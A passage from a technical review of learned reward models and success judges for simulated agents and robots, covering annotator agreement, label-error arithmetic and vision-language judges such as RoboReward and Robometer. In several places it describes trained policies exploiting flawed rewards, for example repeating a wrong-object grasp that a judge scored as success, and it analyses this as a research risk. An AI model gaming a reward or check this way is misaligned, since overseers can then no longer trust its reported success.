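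Later work on robots kept the repeated rounds of training but tried to use less human effort in each. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people supervise twelve robots. One walked among the robots, resetting objects and calling for help when a robot was failing. The other took control of that robot remotely and steered it out of trouble, much like the second person in DeepMind's takeover games. A model then cut the robots' own recordings into stretches that made progress, did nothing, led to failure or recovered from it, and the next round of training used only the helpful ones. The robots reached success rates of 80% to 95% on four tasks. For the same amount of human rescue data, adding the selected stretches made the gains in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large. These results support repeated rounds, but Zhai and colleagues combined the selected stretches with human demonstrations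 instead of training the robots to maximise a learned reward, so the robots had less chance to exploit the model's errors.

A reward model can also be trained on many tasks before it is used on a new one. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, trained one on 200 mostly short robot tasks. Its error on 50 unfamiliar tasks was 35% lower than that of a version trained on only 15. On two of the unfamiliar tasks, policies improved with its rewards succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and 8 of 12, compared with 10 and 5 for the best rival rewards. But the policies learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts, which limited how far their behaviour could depart from what the reward model had already scored.

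Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, let robots keep practising while the reward model stayed fixed. After 30 minutes of practice, including the time for resetting objects, robots succeeded in 60% of trials on three precise insertion tasks, compared with about 23% when their only reward was for finishing. The robots with the learned reward also received the reward for finishing, which would limit the harm from the learned reward's mistakes. DeepMind's agent had no separate reward for finishing. The result suggests that locality is less of an obstacle when the tasks are narrow and something else confirms success, but it doesn't show that a reward learned only from people would last longer.

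### Short-sighted and equally weighted marks

Annotators find it easiest to judge what has just happened. If an agent is asked for an orange duck that is under a cushion, it has to lift the cushion first, but DeepMind's instructions list picking up anything other than the duck as a mistake. An annotator who sees the duck appear would probably still mark this as progress. But in most recordings where an agent is asked for a duck and picks up a cushion, it has made a mistake, so the reward model may also penalise lifting the cushion when that is necessary. The team expected that agents trained on such marks might avoid actions that people often mark as mistakes, even when the goal can't be reached without them.

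The discount makes the agent even more short-sighted, and better marks would not change that. At 0.96 per step, a reward 17 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 100 steps away counts less than 2% as much.

The team also treated every mark as equally important. Finishing a tower and picking up its first block each get one positive mark, and a negative mark doesn't show how much work a mistake has undone. Cao and colleagues give the example of a robot assembling a model aeroplane in nine steps, which has finished six when it drops the screw for the seventh. Progress should fall back to six ninths, because the wing is still in place but the screw has to go in again. If a program simply adds up positive and negative labels, its estimate of progress may hardly fall, or may keep falling below six ninths while the robot fumbles. DeepMind's model can do better because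 its utility depends on what the solver sees, and a roll on the floor looks much the same before and after a failed attempt. However, its loss doesn't require the utilities before and after the attempt to match.

Cao and colleagues therefore asked annotators to mark where each step of the task ended and the intervals in which the robot was doing badly or losing progress. Software turned these marks into a progress curve that keeps the credit for finished steps. In a trial with 12 annotators and 100 recordings, marking both took 1.5 minutes per minute of video. Marking only the bad intervals, which is the closest equivalent to DeepMind's method, took 1.4 minutes, so marking the finished steps as well added only 0.1 minutes. Giving numerical progress scores took 2.6 minutes, and reviewers accepted only 76% of the results without changes, compared with 90% for the combined method.

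The same study has some of the best evidence that marks within an episode are worth collecting. In the second round of training on two toy-assembly tasks, all 12 new recordings for each task were successes, so success labels could not have distinguished between them. Cloning that favoured the moments with more predicted progress succeeded in 9 of 12 trials on the aeroplane and 8 of 12 on a toy car, while ordinary cloning on the same recordings succeeded in 6 of 12 and 5 of 12. Each result comes from only 12 trials, but the difference is in the same direction for both toys.

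Nie and colleagues tested comparisons within an episode more directly. Their annotators identified when progress stalled, when the robot lost something it had achieved, and when it recovered. They did not count a failed grasp as a setback unless the robot had already been holding the object. The reward model learned from these comparisons and from successful demonstrations, in which it treated the share of time elapsed as the amount of progress. On four simulated tasks, the average success rate over the course of training was:

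| What the reward model learned from | Average success during training |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time in successful demonstrations | 19.6% |
| Elapsed time and comparisons of whole episodes | 19.4% |
| Elapsed time and comparisons within episodes | 36.7% |

Comparing whole episodes added nothing here, even though the tasks were fixed and the episodes were easy to compare. This result is the strongest later support for the DeepMind team's decision to compare moments.

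The comparisons also had to be combined with the demonstrations. Without the demonstrations, the model's output varied by only 0.002 within an episode on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it added almost nothing to the reward the robot got for finishing the task. DeepMind's loss discourages this by adding a penalty of 0.69 for every marked stretch across which the utility doesn't change, but it has no equivalent safeguard for the size of one event relative to another. The robot systems add information about the task as a whole. Cao and colleagues use the list of finished steps, Nie and colleagues use elapsed time, and Mao and colleagues use a prediction of whether the task is complete.

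Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, argue for comparing whole episodes, so that a model can learn from large numbers of failed robot recordings in which nobody has marked progress. Software produced the comparisons without new human annotation, based on three assumptions: a success is better than a failure at the same instruction, a recording of the right task is better than one of another task, and a video is better than a version in which part of it runs backwards. The model, trained on more than a million recordings, was 32% better than earlier ones at separating successful episodes from poor ones.

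This is consistent with DeepMind's reasons for avoiding such comparisons, which concerned what *people* can judge when rooms and tasks differ. But it does expose a limitation of utilities learned within episodes, which is that they have no common scale, so a researcher can't use them to tell which of two recordings is better or to pick the best ones for cloning. Differences within an episode are still enough for the reward in reinforcement learning.

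### Smaller gains on questions

Training on the marks improved the agent's movement much more than its answers, possibly in part because of the training settings. The team gave reinforcement learning half the weight of cloning for movement but only a fiftieth for language, so what the agent typed was still mostly an imitation of what people typed. The team may have had good reason to keep the language weight low, since language can deteriorate quickly when an agent is trained to maximize a reward.

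Progress marks also add less when the agent's task is to type an answer. An agent fetching a tissue roll can earn credit for finding it and again for picking it up. An agent counting candles might earn credit for going to the right room, but it types "four" in a single step, so a mark on that answer carries the same information as a success label.

The robots in the later studies don't answer questions, so those studies don't show how to train an agent to do so. For *SIMA 2*, people wrote questions and answers about randomly chosen screenshots, and the researchers rewarded the agent for answering correctly.

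## How far human judges agree and what their errors do to a reward

A reward model learns from people's labels, including the wrong ones. DeepMind's researchers checked the success labels from their simulated rooms several times and found them roughly 90% reliable each time. The effect of the other 10% on a reward depends on why people disagree and how often the agent succeeds.

For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, several raters labelled the same episode in a subset of the Playroom games. The main text reports that, in games between people, individual labels matched the majority label in 87.56% of solver episodes and 91.88% of setter episodes. Results for agents' games were similar. An appendix gives a rougher range of 85–90%.

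In 2022, the Standardised Test Suite's creators mixed episodes with known correct labels into annotators' ordinary work. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that the annotators' balanced accuracy on these episodes was close to 90%. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) put human performance at about 88% on a later set of recordings from the suite, and attribute the shortfall to disagreement between raters.

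### Matching a majority is easier than being right

Comparing a rater's labels with the majority label overstates agreement, because the rater's own label counts toward that majority. Three people who labelled episodes by tossing coins would match their majority 75% of the time. All three would agree in a quarter of episodes, and two of the three would match the majority in the rest.

The same arithmetic shows how often two raters agreed with each other. If three raters label each episode and split two to one on a share *s* of episodes, individual labels match the majority 1 − s/3 of the time, and two raters picked at random agree 1 − 2s/3 of the time. With three raters, a match rate of 87.56% means that they split on 37% of solver episodes and that two raters picked at random agreed only 75% of the time. Agreement between two raters would also be 75% if each episode had only two, and 75%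 or more if it had more than three.

Raw agreement also depends on how common success is. Raters marked 93% of the games in which one person followed another's instruction as successful. If the games with several labels were typical, someone who marked every game successful without watching would have matched the majority about 93% of the time, more often than the real raters did. The 2022 figure is more informative, because that person would score only 50% on balanced accuracy and the reference labels don't depend on the annotator's own vote. It would still overstate how accurate annotators are if the team mostly chose clear-cut episodes as references.

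### Slips, strict judges and unclear cases

Abramson and colleagues named two reasons for disagreement, which were that a word like "near" is ambiguous and that raters sometimes misread or don't pay attention. They did not try to separate the two. The Standardised Test Suite team later did so on a small scale, by reviewing 100 attempts by human players that annotators had marked as failures:

| Why the attempt has a failure label | Attempts |
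|---|---|
| The player made no attempt | 25 |
| The player was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| The player ran out of time | 13 |
| The player couldn't control the figure | 2 |
| The annotator was strict about what counts as finished | 15 |
| The case was ambiguous | 15 |
| The annotator marked a success as a failure | 11 |

Of the 100 failures, 41 came from the judging. Strict annotators failed players for typing something unnecessary in the chat or for making a row in which a potted plant lay on its side. Most of the ambiguous cases involved colours, especially pinks and off-whites, or counting objects when some were out of sight.

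People passed about 73% of the suite, so these 41 in every 100 failures amount to 11 percentage points. If annotators had passed all of them, people would have scored about 84%. In other words, annotators failed about 13% of the attempts they could reasonably have passed, which is close to the 12% error rate implied by an accuracy of 88%. Only about three of the 11 points were plain mistakes, and the rest were differences over standards or over what the scene contained. (The team sampled only failures, so the review can't show how often annotators passed an attempt that had failed.)

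Some ambiguous instructions produce no disagreement among raters. When the Playroom solver lifted the keyboard beside the magenta table instead of the aeroplane, ten raters judging by the instruction alone could all have passed the attempt, and the setter might still have rejected it. High agreement shows that raters interpret the instruction in the same way, but that interpretation may not be what the setter meant.

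Annotators on the Standardised Test Suite also sometimes chose a success marker when they meant failure, or clicked at the wrong moment. A late click doesn't change a yes-or-no label for the whole episode, but it matters if the model learns from shorter clips. Du and colleagues cut each episode into clips of about seven seconds and labelled a clip a success if the agent had succeeded by the end of it, so a mark seven seconds late gives one clip the wrong label. Du and colleagues used the median of the raters' marks, so with three raters a single stray click moves the result very little.

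### Longer videos and finer questions

Two robot studies from 2026 measured agreement on more detailed labels than simply whether the robot had followed its instruction, so their figures are not directly comparable with DeepMind's.

The first, *RoboGaze* (2026), uses 914 clips of robots handling objects, generated by five video models rather than filmed. Two trained annotators independently marked every visible failure in each clip, recording when it happened, what kind it was and how serious it was. Failures included a robot taking the wrong object, but also a hand passing through a cup, a gripper changing shape, and blur that made the scene unreadable.

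The study reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On whether a clip contained any failure, κ was 0.74. The final labels put a failure in 77% of clips. Two annotators who each marked 77% of clips at random would agree 65% of the time, so a κ of 0.74 corresponds to raw agreement of about 91%. Agreement fell as the clips got longer:

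| Length of clip | Clips | κ for any failure | Overlap of marked intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 seconds | 619 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 15–40 seconds | 165 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 40–80 seconds | 95 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Over 80 seconds | 35 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The overlap is the time that both annotators marked divided by the time that either marked. If two annotators each mark a two-second interval and one starts half a second after the other, their overlap is 0.6. The group with the longest clips has only 35 of them, and long clips tended to show two-armed robots, so harder tasks may account for part of the decline.

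Agreement also fell as the questions became more detailed. Three senior annotators labelled 180 of the clips, and κ was 0.76 for whether there was a failure, 0.68 for which of six broad categories it belonged to, and 0.58 for which of 30 types it was. Much of the disagreement about types was between similar ones, such as an object changing shape and an object changing appearance. Agreement was highest for the categories closest to a success label. Across all the clips, κ was 0.81 for whether the robot followed its instruction and 0.79 for progress on the task, but only 0.63 for whether the physics was plausible and 0.58 for image quality.

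In *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a simulator checked whether each of 124,354 attempts by simulated robots succeeded, so nobody had to label that. For 29,500 attempts, Google's Gemini drafted a detailed account of what went wrong, using 36 types of failure (such as losing a grip) and 15 types of unmet condition (such as an object in the wrong position). Two people independently reviewed a subset, and a third settled their differences to produce a reference. The reviewers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, and Gemini's drafts agreed with the reference 82.2% of the time.

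The ten-point gap is hard to interpret. Gemini's score for each attempt is the number of codes the draft and the reference share, divided by the number in either. If the reference lists a lost grip and a wrong position and Gemini lists only the lost grip, the score is 50%. Zhao and colleagues don't give a formula for the human figure, which may use a different measure. The reviewers would also agree more easily if both started from the same draft. The 82.2% is a reasonable guide to how much correction such drafts need, but neither figure measures how well people or models judge success.

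Zhao and colleagues' data show why strict and lenient judges can disagree. Of the 8,988 attempts the simulator counted as successes, 379 contained a failure along the way, such as a dropped object that the robot picked up again. These attempts would pass if judged only on the result, but a judge who cares about how the robot got there might reject them.

### What a second or third opinion can fix

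Suppose each rater is right with probability *p*, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

At p = 0.88, this is 0.681 + 0.279, or 96%. Five raters would reach 98.6%.

Errors from inattention fit the assumption well, because one person's lapse doesn't make another's more likely, but errors from ambiguity don't. Suppose the 12% error rate splits roughly as it did in the review of 100 failures, with three percentage points from plain mistakes and nine from unclear cases. If raters are equally likely to answer either way on an unclear case, 18% of episodes must be unclear. A majority vote of three raters, or even a hundred, is then right about 91% of the time, because it removes nearly all the plain mistakes but none of the errors on unclear episodes.

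Differences in strictness fall somewhere in between. If one rater accepts a cup within half a metre as "near", another within one metre and a third within two, their majority label follows the one-metre rule. The majority label is then consistent, though the person giving the instruction might have preferred another threshold. A written rule gives the same consistency without the extra labels, provided that annotators apply it. In the *RoboGaze* study, annotators flagged 73 failures that seemed to fit none of the 30 types, and a senior annotator resolved 52 of them by applying rules already in the guide.

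Adding only a second rater can leave balanced accuracy unchanged. If ties count as failures, as in the Playroom, an episode passes only when both raters pass it. Two raters who are each 88% accurate would pass 77.4% of real successes and 1.4% of real failures. Their balanced accuracy would be (77.4% + 98.6%)/2, or 88%, the same as for one rater. The much stricter label could be useful if false successes are the main worry, but it is a poor way to find failures in games between people. Most of those games succeed, so many of the resulting "failures" would be successes that one rater had doubted.

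### When successes are rare

If an agent succeeds in 50 of 1,000 episodes, a judge who is right 88% of the time about both successes and failures will label 44 of the successes correctly. The judge will also label 12% of the 950 failures, or 114 episodes, as successes. Only 28% of the 158 episodes labelled successes are actual successes.

The table repeats the calculation for agents at other levels, treating their published success rates as exact:

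| Agent | Success rate | Labelled successes that are real | Labelled failures that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical beginner | 5% | 28% | 99% |
| Playroom agent trained by cloning alone | 20% | 65% | 97% |
| Best Playroom agent | 57% | 91% | 85% |
| Playhouse agent trained on progress marks | 89% | 98% | 48% |

The problem reverses as the agent improves. More than half of the last agent's labelled failures would actually be successes, which matters because the failures show what the agent still has to learn.

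The first row is probably too pessimistic for an agent that fails in obvious ways. Raters judged that the Playroom agent that couldn't see had succeeded on only 2.27% of its instructions, so they can't have accepted 12% of its failures. If a judge accepted only 2.27% of failures, about two-thirds of the beginner's labelled successes would be real. People are good at recognising when an agent has done nothing. The 12% rate is more plausible for near misses, such as a cup left slightly too far away, which become common only once the agent is fairly competent. Even so, false successes are another reason to begin with imitation.

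### What disagreement does to the reward

A success model trained on one label per episode learns to output the share of raters who would pass that episode. If raters make independent mistakes 12% of the time, the best possible output is 0.88 for a clear success and 0.12 for a clear failure. The difference is 0.76 instead of 1, so the agent learns more slowly, but it still gets more reward for succeeding than for failing.

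Disagreement about thresholds can even help. Suppose 90% of people accept a cup as "near" at half a metre, 50% at one metre and 10% at two metres. A model trained on their separate labels would give rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the agent would learn to bring the cup close enough that almost everyone would call it near. If the researchers replaced the labels with the majority verdict before training the model, the reward would jump from 0 to 1 at one metre, and the agent would have no reason to bring the cup any closer.

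Errors that raters share are more dangerous. Suppose an agent must count the candles in a room, and one is behind the sofa. If it answers without moving, raters who watch from its viewpoint won't see that candle either and may all accept the wrong answer. The reward model would then learn to reward counting without looking around, and adding raters would only reinforce the error. Strict rating can do similar harm, because an agent that loses reward whenever it types something unnecessary may stop asking questions, including useful ones.

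There is little direct evidence on how much label errors affect a policy trained on them. Du and colleagues compared two models, with balanced accuracies of 99.1% and 95.0%, that picked out successful demonstrations of a robot arm inserting a large gear. Policies cloned from the demonstrations they accepted succeeded in 33% and 30% of 100 trials, a difference that could easily be chance. But a cloned policy only copies a few failed demonstrations by human operators, whereas reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model wrongly accepts. Du and colleagues wanted a closer study of false positives and false negatives before anyone used such a model as a reward.

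### When the questions change with the agent

In live sessions, people both choose what to ask and judge the result, and they tend to go easier on weaker agents. The DeepMind team also found that scores varied between people and between sessions with the same person.

Giving a weak agent easier instructions can make it score much closer to a strong one, even when every verdict is correct. Suppose the weak agent succeeds at 70% of easy instructions and 20% of hard ones, and the strong agent at 90% and 60%. If both get equal numbers of each kind, they score 45% and 75%. If people instead make 80% of the weak agent's instructions easy, its score rises to 60% and the gap halves.

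The same thing could hide progress during training. As an agent improves between rounds of annotation, people may give it harder tasks, so its success rate may barely move. Adding raters would not help, because the judgements are already accurate and the difference comes from the tasks. The Standardised Test Suite avoids the problem by giving every agent the same recorded situations.

Judges can change even when the situations are fixed, as the rising expectations of the people in Ji and Chen's experiments suggest. For recorded episodes, a drop in annotators' accuracy on the reference set, whose labels are known, would show that their standards or attention had shifted. A live session happens only once, so it can't include this test, but other people can label the recording afterwards, as raters did for the Playroom's live games.

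### One rater on many episodes, or several on few

DeepMind's 364,690 episodes with progress marks had an average of 1.2 annotators each. With the same number of viewings, three annotators could have marked each of about 146,000 episodes.

Labelling each episode once, as the team did, is mostly the better choice statistically. Suppose researchers compare two agents that each succeed about half the time. With single labels at 88% accuracy, the measured difference shrinks to 0.76 of the real one, so they need 1/0.76², or 1.7, times as many labels as they would with a perfect judge. With a majority vote of three, they need only 1/0.92², or 1.2, times as many episodes, but each episode takes three labels, so they need 3.5 times as many labels in all. Single labels are therefore twice as efficient. The same number of labels also covers more episodes, which gives a reward model a wider range of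 rooms, objects and phrasings of instructions to train on.

That calculation leaves out the cost of recording episodes. Recording costs almost nothing in a simulator, but a physical robot needs time for each attempt and someone to reset the scene. If mistakes are independent, three raters are the better choice once recording an episode costs more than about 3.3 times as much as labelling it. If most errors come from unclear cases, as in the earlier example, the extra raters correct fewer of them, and the threshold rises to about 13 times the labelling cost.

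For the agent that succeeds 5% of the time, researchers could send only the 158 episodes labelled as successes to a second rater and keep those that both raters accept. If the raters' mistakes are independent, about 39 real successes and 14 false ones remain, which raises the share of real successes from 28% to 74%. This takes 16% more labels, whereas using three raters on every episode would take 200% more and raise the share to only 56%. However, the two-rater method loses 11 of the 50 real successes.

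Episodes used to test a reward model need more careful labeling than those used to train it. Training averages out a rater's occasional mistake over many similar episodes, but in a test each wrong label causes a correct judgment to be scored as an error. If a single rater with 88% balanced accuracy labeled an even mix of successes and failures, a perfect model would score about 88%, and researchers couldn't tell it from one that had learned to copy some of the rater's errors.

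## Vision-language models as judges and the human labels they still need

A network that learns to judge success from human labels alone has to learn from them what a cactus looks like and what "left of" means, as well as what people accept as success. A vision-language model has already learned much about objects and words in pretraining, so it might need fewer labels, or work better when the task or the camera changes. Du and colleagues tested this at DeepMind in 2023 with a method they called SuccessVQA, where VQA stands for visual question answering.

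### Success as a question about a clip

Du and colleagues trained Flamingo, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, to watch an eight-frame video clip and answer yes or no to a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The training data were 546,887 human-labelled recordings of people and agents in DeepMind's simulated house. They counted an episode as a success if the model answered yes for any of its clips.

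For comparison, they used a purpose-built model similar to the 2020 evaluation model, trained on the same recordings. The table gives the balanced accuracy of both.

| Test recordings | Purpose-built model | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings from the same sources | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| New agents, familiar tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New agents, new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

Neither model had trouble with new agents. The 2020 model did, but it was trained only on games played by people, while this training set included many recordings of agents. A success model can apparently be reused for new agents as long as the tasks stay the same.

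The new tasks included arranging objects in a square and pushing a toy train with a bird. The arranging tasks in training had used only other shapes, such as arcs and triangles, and neither toy had appeared in training. On the new tasks, the purpose-built model did no better than chance, and Flamingo did only slightly better. If Flamingo's answers were used as rewards of 1 or 0, successes would receive 0.19 more than failures on average, compared with 0.67 at a balanced accuracy of 83.4%.

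Pretraining could not replace the human labels either, since Flamingo performed close to chance before it was trained on them. Du and colleagues also tried the model on videos of everyday chores filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing them. After training, it reached 99% on the training videos but 62% on new ones.

Pretraining helped most when the camera moved. People steered a robot arm through 101,789 attempts at inserting or removing small, medium and large gears, and annotators labelled each recording for all six tasks. DeepMind's robotics team built a separate image classifier for each task. On the camera they were trained on, these classifiers scored 97% to 99%, against 82% to 96% for the pretrained Flamingo. On a camera at the back of the basket, the classifiers for inserting medium and large gears fell to 53% and 51%, while Flamingo stayed at 90% on both. Flamingo did better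 on five of the six tasks from this angle, so a lab that moved its camera would have had much less to relabel.

Du and colleagues then trained a policy for each task by behavior cloning on the demonstrations that Flamingo accepted. The policies succeeded in 55% to 75% of trials, with 20 trials per task.

### Making failures out of successes

SuccessVQA needed a large set of human labels for every environment. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, set out to train a judge that would work for many robots, using recordings that already existed. Most of these came from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations. Nearly all such demonstrations succeed, so Lee and colleagues had to make failures from them, and did so in two ways:

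- They changed the instruction. If a robot had put a pepper in a pot on the stove, the recording would be a partial success for an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure for one to clean the pot.
- They cut the video short, keeping the instruction, so that the recording ended before the robot had finished.

Swapped-instruction negatives use random instructions. Here, GPT-5 mini instead described the recording and planned a series of new instructions, each closer than the last to what the robot had done. A smaller model wrote them out, and GPT-5 mini checked the results.

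The training data also included real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people at several universities run robot policies on tasks of their own choosing. They score each attempt from 0 to 100, and Lee and colleagues converted these scores to the scale they used for all recordings:

1. nothing relevant to the instruction has changed;
2. there is a small change towards the goal;
3. there is good progress, but the robot has missed a major requirement or several smaller ones;
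4. the robot has missed one minor requirement;
5. the robot has met every requirement.

Lee and colleagues chose a five-level progress scale after an experiment in simulation, where the true progress was known. They trained vision-language models to predict either success or progress, and used the predictions as rewards. Policies learned nearly as fast from predicted progress as from the simulator's true success signal, but significantly more slowly from predicted success. This is probably because a wrong "yes" gives a failure the full reward, whereas a progress score is often off by only one level. Five levels worked as well as a continuous scale, and the team expected people to apply them more consistently.

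### How accurate the scores are

To compare judges, Lee and colleagues used the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|,

where r̂ᵢ is the judge's score for recording *i* and rᵢ is the correct one. An MAE of 1 means that the scores are off by one level on average. If all five levels were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would have an MAE of 1.2.

In simulation, a reward model's accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policies trained on it. This suggests that researchers can screen reward models on recordings before they spend time on a robot. But most of the models tested were the same network at different stages of training, so the correlation may be weaker across different kinds of models.

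The test set for real robots has 2,831 episodes of tasks that don't appear in the training data. One person checked each episode and could accept or reject its score, and Lee and colleagues discarded the episodes whose scores were rejected. They compared 22 models, including two that they had trained from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL, one with eight billion parameters (8B) and one with four billion (4B).

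| Model | MAE, all sources | MAE, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.917 | 1.058 |

GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its accuracy. It had helped to create and check the artificial failures, and the person verifying each test episode saw its reasons for accepting the score and may have been inclined to agree. Most episodes on which it disagreed with the proposed score had already been removed. It came fifth on the 1,000 RoboArena episodes, which people had originally scored.

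No model was reliable on every set of recordings. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place recordings but 1.39 on recordings of two arms handling a towel.

### Teaching a real robot with each judge

Lee and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were new to RoboReward. The policy had already learned from demonstrations. During reinforcement learning, its reward came from either a person, RoboReward 8B, or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. The person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

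| Source of reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The ranking is the same on both tasks and matches the ranking of the judges by error on the test set. With 20 trials each, the gap between RoboReward and the person could be partly chance, particularly for the drawer, where they differ by only two trials. The person had to judge at least 86 episodes for each task, because each took 6,000 steps of practice in episodes of at most 70 steps.

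Gemini made some mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the failed attempt, it wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and pulled. It had recognised the objects correctly but then described what usually happens next.

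### Learning from failures that nobody has scored

RoboReward gives one score to a whole episode. Liang and colleagues wanted their model, Robometer, to output a reward for every frame. For a successful demonstration, they could measure progress by the share of time elapsed. This doesn't work for a failed attempt, because the robot may come close, then drop the object and never recover. Scoring every frame by hand would be expensive.

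They therefore trained Robometer both to predict progress in successful demonstrations and to compare whole recordings, where a failure needs no progress score.

Liang and colleagues measured what each ingredient added, using new recordings in which the robot failed, partly succeeded or succeeded. Kendall's τ measures how well the final rewards rank these recordings, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one.

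| Training | Kendall's τ | Average reward of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in successes | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| + comparisons, without real failures | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| + comparisons with real failures | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Ignoring ties, these values of τ mean the model ordered about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. More than two-thirds of the improvement came from having to compare recordings, before the model had learned from any real failure.

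Another common measure barely reflected this improvement. It is based on whether the predicted reward rises over time in successful recordings, and all three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.95 out of 1. A version can score high on this measure even if its predicted reward rises almost as much during failures.

In reinforcement learning on a real arm, Robometer's rewards raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward 4B. On a two-stage task, the policy went from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. According to Liang and colleagues, RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object. The software then ended the episode as a success, so the policy learned to repeat the mistake. People still had to put the objects back between attempts.

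A method that works "without additional human annotation" can still rely on existing human labels. Comparing a failure with a success requires identifying which is which, and Robometer did this using labels or scores that came with the recordings. For RoboArena, people had provided those labels or scores.

### Specialised judges on unfamiliar recordings

These results suggest that training a vision-language model to judge makes it better at judging, but Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) found the opposite in *FailBench*. They collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, twelve real and two simulated, and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. About three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, and the rest were staged by people or created afterwards with software. The labels came from the original sources, but the researchers inspected about a quarter of the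 attempts and replaced any whose label looked wrong or doubtful.

The best model was Gemini 3 Flash, with an average balanced accuracy of 77%, followed by Google's open model Gemma 4 with 75%. All five models built to detect robot failures did worse than every general model except the smallest. They also did no better than the models they had been trained from:

| Specialised judge | Balanced accuracy | Before specialised training |
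|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 62.7% | 62.9% |
| RoboReward 8B | 61.9% | 67.5% |
| ViFailback | 58.7% | 67.5% |
| RoboFAC | 51.4% | 55.5% |
| FailSense | 50.3% | 50.6% |

The differences for Guardian and FailSense are negligible. But Guardian did well on two sources that its developers created. On the other eleven, it scored 59.6%, compared with 63.9% for the original model.

RoboFAC shows how a weak judge can score well on its own dataset. Its developers reported 80.6% accuracy on a test set in which 79.7% of the episodes were failures. FailBench's sample from the same source had 30 failures and 30 successes, and RoboFAC labeled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures. A judge with those error rates would score about 81% on the original test.

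The hardest source was a set of 124 attempts at assembling parts on a board, with a person steering the arm. No model scored above 60% in the main comparison, though Gemma got 60.8% in a repeat run, a difference of about one attempt. Success here depends on whether a peg is fully seated or a gripper has closed on a part, which may be visible in only a few dozen pixels. Four of the sources also included force or sound recordings, but none of the judges used them.

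Cropping the video to the relevant region helped a little. Gemini 3 Flash first drew a box around that region, without being told the outcome, and then judged the cropped video. Its average rose from 77.3% to 79.7%, but its score on assembly was still only 59.1%, up from 56.7%. A majority vote of the three best judges raised the average by about two points but reached only 55% on assembly.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read through some of the judges' mistakes, mostly Gemma's, since it writes out its reasoning. Gemma tended to answer "success" in doubtful cases. When a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer, its reasoning left open whether the toy was in the drawer or only next to it, but its answer was "success". In another video, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help,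 since Gemma's wrong answers came with more of it than its right ones. The researchers read only a small share of the errors, and did so informally. The bias is also not universal, since RoboFAC and ViFailback labeled nearly everything a failure.

For a reward, a bias towards success is worse than random error, because an agent can learn to produce doubtful cases.

### Why RoboReward wins one test and loses the other

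RoboReward 8B came first among 22 models in its developers' comparison, and in FailBench it was worse than the model it was trained from. Part of the explanation is the metric. FailBench includes 100 clips from RoboReward's own test set, and on these Gemini 3 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 86%, against 71% for RoboReward 8B. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 3 Flash was only twelfth. The two tests rank these judges in opposite orders on clips from the same collection, so unfamiliar robots or tasks can't be the reason. (The selection of clips may contribute, because FailBench used only those with scores of 2, 3 or 5.)

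Two judges can have the same mean absolute error but different balanced accuracy. Suppose half the clips deserve a 5 and half a 3, and only a 5 counts as success. A judge that always answers 4 has a mean absolute error of 1 and a balanced accuracy of 50%. A judge that answers 5 for every success and 1 for every failure has the same error but a balanced accuracy of 100%. Training on scored examples teaches a model how the scale works, for instance that a nearly finished task gets a 4. This reduces its error even if it gets no better at telling success from failure.

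RoboReward's mistakes in FailBench fit this account. They overlapped heavily with those of RoboFAC, which rejected nearly everything, so RoboReward must have rejected roughly half or more of all successes. A score of 4 for a finished task is off by only one point on the five-level scale, but it marks a success as a failure if only a 5 counts as success.

The artificial failures explain more of it. Lee and colleagues trained versions of the 4B model with and without them:

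| Training data | MAE, all sources | MAE, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

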